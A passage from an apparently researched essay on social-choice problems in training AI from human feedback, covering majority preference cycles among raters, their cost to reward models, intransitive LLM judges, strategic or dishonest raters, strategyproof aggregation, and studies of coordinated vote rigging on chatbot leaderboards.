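The theorem also gives little information about lists of ordinary length. With four raters, three responses can't form a cycle. Each of the three majorities would need at least three votes, for a total of nine, but a rater with a consistent ranking can supply only two. The shortest possible cycle has four responses, and the four raters must each rank them in the same circular order but from a different starting point. The probability of this is 1 in 2,304. For k responses, the proof's upper limit on the probability of no cycle is therefore about (2303/2304)^(k/4), which guarantees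 at least a 50% probability of a cycle only at about 6,400 responses.

The true number is probably much lower, because the proof uses only groups of four that share no responses. A list of 30 responses contains 27,405 groups of four, and on average 12 of them are cyclic.

The guarantee is even weaker when the weights are unequal. If the largest weight is three times the smallest, the bound reaches 50% at about 330,000 responses for three raters and at more than 900 million for five.

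Raters usually see only a few responses to each prompt. UltraFeedback, a dataset that several of these papers use, has four per prompt. But a language model can write any number of responses during training, and the reward model has to score all of them, including the great majority that no rater sees. The theorem's long lists are therefore relevant to reward models, although no panel has ranked a list that long.

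### Learning without scores

Another approach, proposed by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to model pairwise preferences directly. Their preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle. Training is then a game between two copies of the language model, where each is trained to write responses that raters would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can improve its chances of being preferred by changing how it responds. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators.

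If three responses form a cycle with majorities of two thirds, any fixed choice loses to one of the others. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. A cycle among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner doesn't affect the equilibrium, even though it would prevent any reward model from matching every majority.

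They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely on a long list. With an odd number of raters, its probability falls at the rate Sauermann found under impartial culture, apart from logarithmic factors, and with an even number it falls roughly like 1/k. Their new result is that these rates hold for any Luce model with bounded weights. Even a response with a much larger weight than its rivals will eventually lose to one of them if the list keeps growing. The probability of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero if some raters hold arbitrary rankings, as long as those who follow the model form more than a bare majority of the panel.

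The proven bound is very loose here too. For three raters and equal weights, it falls below 100% only when there are more than about 10³⁰ responses. The looseness comes from the proof, since simulations by Liu and colleagues with much shorter lists agree well with the predicted rate.

Liu and colleagues see the mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only in a limited sense. If 51% of raters prefer one response to every other, the equilibrium gives that response every time, whatever the other 49% prefer. When there is a cycle, the mixture depends on the margins rather than on how many people favor each response. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c and 51% prefer c to a. The equilibrium then gives c 62.5% of the time, a 31% and b 6%, although c's only victory is the narrowest of the three.

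The contrast with RLHF is also sharpest in the limit that Liu and colleagues analyse, where the penalty for moving away from the original model tends to zero for both methods. With a larger penalty, RLHF keeps some variety too, as the example with τ = 1 shows.

### What a cycle costs

Dong and colleagues measured the harm from cycles by how much worse a reward model predicts raters' choices. They use the standard training loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, the best possible scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, which is 9% higher than the 0.637 for a model that predicts the true proportions. If the three majorities are only 51%, the increase is 0.03%. Under random voting, cycles are most likely when contests are close, which is also when getting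 the order wrong raises a reward model's loss the least.

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. A richer embedding lets the model separate them, but it can also expose cycles that a cruder one averaged away. Dong and colleagues' main result splits the excess loss into two parts, one from distinctions that the embedding misses and one from preferences that no scores can fit. They prove a lower limit on the second part that grows with the frequency and margins of the cycles. The same split applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

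They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human votes on chatbot responses from the MT-Bench collection. As the embedding became richer, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate richness. In real data, however, the second part can be positive even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer a to c. These majorities are transitive, but no Bradley–Terry scores fit all three percentages, because scores that match the first two predict that about 69% prefer a to c.

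A reward model can also be almost always right even when a cycle is nearly certain. In surveys from national elections, about 0.06% of triples of parties or candidates form a cycle. A prompt with 100 responses has 161,700 triples, so at that rate about 100 of them would be cyclic. This is only an illustration, because we have no particular reason to expect opinions about chatbot responses to resemble opinions about political parties.

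Even with 100 cyclic triples, some order of the responses contradicts at most 100 of the 4,950 majorities, or 2%. One way to find such an order is to pick any response, put those that beat it above it and the rest below, and repeat within each part. Two responses end up in the wrong order only if they form a cycle with the response that separated them, and each cyclic triple can cause only one such error. Bradley–Terry training may well contradict more majorities, but the training method, rather than the cycles, causes the additional errors.

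Ranking two responses in the wrong order matters less if both are good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three raters each. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response.

### Cycles that are not majority cycles

Papers on AI training often report "intransitive preferences", but many of them mean something other than a cycle among majorities of raters.

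Some of the cycles are artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 examples from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on several criteria. It created cycles by selecting cases and changing the criterion from pair to pair. For instance, one response beats a second on honesty, the second beats a third on helpfulness, and the third beats the first on another criterion. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built similar tests and added a fourth response that beats the other three. Giving each response a single score gets at most five of the six comparisons right, while the models in the paper that can represent cycles learned all six. These tests show what such models can learn, but they can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur, because the cases were selected to produce them.

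Other cycles are between whole language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, and found a cycle among three of the weaker ones, though different users had voted on different prompts. The original Nash learning paper shows how such a cycle can arise even if everyone agrees on the quality of every response. Suppose quality is a number from 1 to 9. One model gives responses of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second gives 1, 6 or 8, and a third gives 3, 5 or 7. The first model then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

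A third group of studies tests how consistently a single AI model judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three models on long-form answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), AI judges compared 16 summaries of each document, and 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. Sixteen summaries contain 560 triples, so these percentages are compatible with a low rate per triple.

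The rate of intransitivity also depends on how the judge's verdict is calculated. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) used a small Llama model to compare pairs of responses. About 22% to 23% of the tests violated transitivity when the verdict was the model's most likely one, compared with 2% to 4% when it was the average over all the verdicts the model might give.

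A single inconsistent judge can produce these cycles, without the disagreement between voters that causes Condorcet's cycle. A panel of judges identical to that one would reproduce the same cycle unanimously. Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a consistent ranking, so their theorem doesn't describe inconsistent judges.

### Majority cycles in feedback data

Counting majority cycles requires several people to judge the same three or more responses, and a record of each person's preferences. Much of the available data doesn't meet this condition, often because only one person judged each pair of responses.

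When several people do judge the same responses, developers may remove the cycles before anyone counts them. OpenAssistant, an open project in which over 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations, asked several of them to rank the same replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project merged the rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a Condorcet method. This method starts with the strongest pairwise preference and adds the others in order of strength, but skips any that would complete a cycle. The merged ranking is therefore always transitive and doesn't show whether the method skipped any preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, treats cycles as likely labelling errors. If a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the developers correct the comparisons responsible or give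 them less weight.

The best measurements of cycles come from comparisons of images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare posters, flyers, logos and other graphic designs made by four image generators. Two groups of five designers judged nine criteria between them, including typography, colour harmony and overall preference, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Each designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and the researchers converted these choices into a ranking. They found no inconsistent triples in any designer's released judgements, so any cycle in the group's preferences comes from disagreement between designers.

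If five people rank four images at random, their majority preferences contain a cycle 21.1% of the time. None of the nine criteria exceeded this rate. Zhu and colleagues also applied their test to images from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), a collection of mostly photo-like pictures whose test set has rankings by several people. With five raters and four images, 6.0% of cases contained a cycle.

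On every criterion, at least two of three statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the designers judged at random. But the designers agreed only weakly with one another. On overall preference, their agreement was about 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cycle rates are also imprecise. With 80 prompts, a true rate of 21% could easily appear as anything from 12% to 30%.

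Cycles were much more common in both image collections than the election surveys would suggest. Four alternatives contain four triples, so a rate of 0.06% per triple would produce a cycle in at most 0.24% of cases. The main difference may be the number of people, since the election surveys averaged nearly 1,700 respondents and each image panel had five. In the Luce example with weights 3, 2 and 1, a panel of five people produces a cycle 3.2% of the time with only three responses, although the population has no cycle. A rate of 6.0% with four images is therefore no evidence that the wider population's opinion about the images is cyclic.

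No comparable count for written responses has turned up. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* noted in 2025 that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Community Alignment, a dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), may be more suitable, because at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. A count would require each person's preferences on every pair of responses, not just their favourite. Panels of ten would still produce some cycles by chance. Comparing the rates of cycles for random subsets of three, five, seven and nine raters would help to distinguish these from cycles in the wider population's preferences, because cycles that come only from small samples should become rarer as the panels grow.

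## 2024 to 2026: strategic raters in feedback for AI models

A person who compares AI responses for a developer may answer dishonestly to make the finished model behave as they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't directly apply here, because it concerns rules that pick one winner from full rankings. Each rater compares only a few pairs of responses, often different pairs from other raters. Training turns the pooled answers into scores and then into a policy, which gives each possible response some probability.

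The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies if every rater ranks the same responses and the trained model always gives the one with the highest score. Even then, the proven general minimums on how often a voter can gain by lying are far too small to matter for a realistic panel. Finding out whether raters have a reason to lie requires examining how the training uses their answers.

### Why a third response matters

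When a majority of raters decides between two responses, honesty is always optimal. Raters can have a reason to lie when the developer pools comparisons among three or more responses, because reward-model training then behaves like the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, inferred from the Borda count's known weaknesses that raters can gain by misreporting, but did not test whether any do.

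Suppose five raters each compare all three pairs of responses to a prompt. Raters 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c; rater 3 ranks them b, a, c; rater 4 ranks them b, c, a; and rater 5 ranks them c, a, b. Rater 3 can help b by falsely choosing c over a. The results in the table are for training that starts with the three responses equally likely and uses a weak penalty for changing the model (τ = 0.1).

| Response | Wins, all honest | Final probability | Wins, rater 3 lies | Final probability |
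|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 50% | 5 | 6% |
| b | 6 | 50% | 6 | 93% |
| c | 3 | 0.01% | 4 | 0.4% |

One false answer makes the model give rater 3's favourite almost every time, although three of the five raters prefer a to b. The lie is also hard to spot, because rater 3's answers now fit a consistent ranking, b, c, a, which is the same as rater 4's.

With a stronger penalty, the same lie usually backfires. If τ is 1, the lie raises the probability of b only from 41.2% to 42.7%, but raises that of c from 18% to 25%. Rater 3 then gains only if their preference for a over c is less than about a fifth as strong as their preference for b over a.

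Rater 3 also needs to know that a and b are close. In a large panel that answers at random, a rater with no information loses on average by lying, as a voter does under plurality. The lie is as likely to put c ahead of b as to put b ahead of a, and it is twice as likely to put c ahead of a as to do either.

### How much one rater can change

The number of raters per item determines how much a single answer matters, whether it is a lie or a mistake. When n raters choose between two responses by majority, one rater decides the outcome if the other n − 1 split evenly. The table gives the probability of an even split when each of the others is equally likely to choose either response, and when each has a 60% chance of choosing the more popular one.

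| Raters (n) | Opinion split 50–50 | Opinion split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 35% |
| 101 | 8% | 1% |
| 1,001 | 2.5% | 3 in 100 billion |

In a panel of five, one rater's chance of changing the result depends little on whether opinion is evenly split, but in a panel of 1,001 a modest lead reduces that chance to almost zero. A dataset with millions of comparisons may still consist of very small panels. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users write their own prompts, so there is often only one judgement of a given pair of responses.

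However, a reward model learns from features that many responses share rather than treating each item separately, and this can either dilute a rater's effect or spread it. Suppose a dataset has a million comparisons, and in 200 of them exactly one of the two responses recommends a certain product. One rater judges 40 of these and always picks the recommendation, while the other raters split 80 to 80. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the reward model predicts that people prefer the recommendation 60% of the time, and applies this to every future prompt where the product could come up, even though the rater supplied only 0.004% of the data. If the feature were a common one, such as greater length, and appeared in half a million comparisons, the same 40 answers would move its win rate from 50% to 50.004%.

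### What it costs to rule out lying

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that two existing methods for combining feedback from diverse raters are not strategyproof. The paper assumes that each response has a list of numerical features and that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of them.

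In one of their examples, response a has features (½, ½) and response b has features (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. If both are honest, response a gives a total satisfaction of 1 and response b gives ¾, so the method chooses a. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as rater 2 likes it, their preferences on that feature cancel out and the method chooses b. Rater 1's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and rater 2's falls from ½ to zero.

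They also show that a single liar can reduce average satisfaction from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero. In this rather extreme example, all the other raters have mild preferences, and the liar claims one as strong as all of theirs combined, for a feature that nobody values. The method estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses, so raters can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than they would if they were following their real preferences.

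Strategyproof methods avoid this but can perform badly in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with n raters, none can guarantee more than 1/n of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 1% with 100 raters. Suppose all the raters have different favourites but share a second choice, which they like almost as much. It is best to give that second choice. However, Gibbard's 1978 extension of the theorem to rules that use chance implies that a strategyproof method can only draw at random from dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed responses. A dictatorship gives one rater's favourite, which the others may not like at all. When there are many possible responses, a rule restricted to two will probably miss the shared second choice.

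Like the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result concerns the worst case and does not show how often it occurs. It also allows every possible ranking of the responses. Under stronger assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues do much better by estimating each rater's weights separately and using the median weight for each feature. If five raters' weights on a feature are −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 2, and the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the median stays at 0.5, but the average rises from 0.46 to about 20.

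Estimation errors still let raters gain somewhat by lying. With d features, n raters and m comparisons per rater, the possible gain is proportional to √(d/m), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost satisfaction has two parts, proportional to √(d/n) and n√(d/m), ignoring logarithmic factors and how well the data cover the possible policies. For the second part to approach zero as the panel grows, the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than n². The method also requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, which it can't do if, for instance, more thorough answers are always longer.

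Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof. They also assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features. They further assume that raters always choose the response they prefer and that the finished model faces the same mix of two-way choices as the raters did. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives everyone the same average satisfaction as if a randomly chosen rater settled each choice. When choices are settled that way, raters who answer falsely can only hurt themselves.

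The example with five raters shows how both conclusions can be right. Rater 3's lie leaves b's average win rate at 60%, but lowers a's from 60% to 50% and raises c's from 30% to 40%. If the model only chooses between pairs in these proportions, the lie does nothing for b and helps c at a's expense. The lie helps b when further training pushes the model toward the response with the highest score, because b then only has to score higher than a. Chatbot training is closer to this second case, especially when the penalty for changing the model is weak.

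The assumption that raters answer without noise also matters. Suppose an honest rater would choose y over y′ 70% of the time. If a randomly chosen rater's answer decides each question, this rater does better by choosing y every time. Whether this counts as lying is debatable, and Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately exclude raters who correct their own random errors.

Letting a randomly chosen rater decide has no guaranteed minimum performance. It does very badly when a large majority has a slight preference and a few people feel strongly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, with the chatbot data coming from 2,387 people. In all four datasets it lost only a limited share of the best achievable satisfaction, because none of them had this pattern of opinion.

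### Rewarding honest answers

Developers could also change what raters earn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several payment schemes, including some based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their reports cause to others. In the example with two raters, an honest rater 1 gets ½ and pays nothing. If rater 1 lies, they get ¾ but pay the ½ that rater 2 loses, leaving ¼. Rater 1 therefore has no reason to lie, but the developer would have to bill its raters according to how much everyone values the model's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many cases.

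If the developer can later check the answers, it can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give more weight to workers whose earlier reports proved correct. They prove that workers who want influence do best by reporting honestly. Over T rounds, the total shortfall compared with the most accurate worker grows like √T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The median does worse here because it never gives full weight to the best worker. Their main application is traffic reports, which road sensors can confirm afterwards, but sensors can't check subjective judgments such as which of two poems is better.

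For matters of taste, a developer can compare raters with one another. The simplest scheme pays two raters when they agree, but this can reward conformity. A rater who prefers y′ and knows that 70% of the others prefer y will earn more by choosing y. More elaborate schemes use the fact that a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs bonuses and penalties of this kind for pairwise comparisons and tests them on data about sushi and music. Honesty is then an equilibrium, since each rater earns the most by being honest if everyone else is. A rater who cares more about the model's behaviour than about the bonus can still misreport.

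### Coordinated votes on leaderboards

The motive to manipulate is clearest on public leaderboards, because a high rank is good publicity for a model's developer. These leaderboards often use Bradley–Terry scores, which violate IIA, so votes about other models can also change a model's position.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, an average of only about 206 votes for each possible pair. In these simulations, a few hundred coordinated votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. An earlier estimate, which considered only votes on the promoted model itself, was that raising a model one place would take over 10,000 votes. In one demonstration, coordinated voting raised a model 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it one place.

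*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes, and with about 10% some models rose by as many as 20 places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals moved most easily, which helps explain why a few hundred votes can sometimes be enough to move a model up in a much larger collection.

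The number of votes required grew roughly in proportion to dataset size. If neighbouring models were exactly tied in quality, it should grow only as the square root, as it does for coalitions in an evenly split electorate. Proportional growth suggests that most of the quality gaps between neighbouring models are real. For a leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000 votes, which is difficult to collect unnoticed if voters must verify their accounts.

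Both groups used stored votes to avoid corrupting a live leaderboard, so they measured what manipulation could achieve, not how often it happens. A few votes can also affect the ranking when nobody is cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a well-chosen 0.003% of the votes can change which models are at the top.

### Do raters actually misreport?

People change their behaviour when they know an algorithm is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some ignored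 content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. But these users were shaping their own recommendations, while a paid rater may never use the model.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied people in a situation closer to a rater's. In five experiments, participants decided whether to accept proposed splits of a few dollars. Those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, this continued after they learned that the training had ended, and the researchers did not ask about motives. Kool suggested that the participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, in which case they were not acting strategically.

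There seems to be no direct evidence that preference raters lie to steer a model. However, Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied on screening questions to get better-paid work. Lying about who they are can distort the makeup of the panel even if these workers then judge the responses honestly.

Low effort and unstable opinions are much better documented than strategic rating. For the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports removing more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks and screening for copied text and suspected use of AI tools. In an experiment on correcting AI-generated labels, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators had a weak tendency to overlook errors, which saved them work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

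Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the answers annotators give do not express a settled preference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The errors also tended in one direction, so collecting more answers of the same kind would not average them out. Bias in the data therefore does not by itself show that raters answered strategically.

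Filtering out inconsistent answers does little to stop strategic raters, because their false answers can be consistent, as rater 3's are. A better test, adapted from the design of Cen and colleagues, would give randomly chosen groups of raters different accounts of how the developer will use their answers. Careless raters should make about the same errors in every group. Strategic raters should answer honestly when told each comparison stands alone, but rank their favourite's closest rival lower when told the developer will pool all comparisons into one score.
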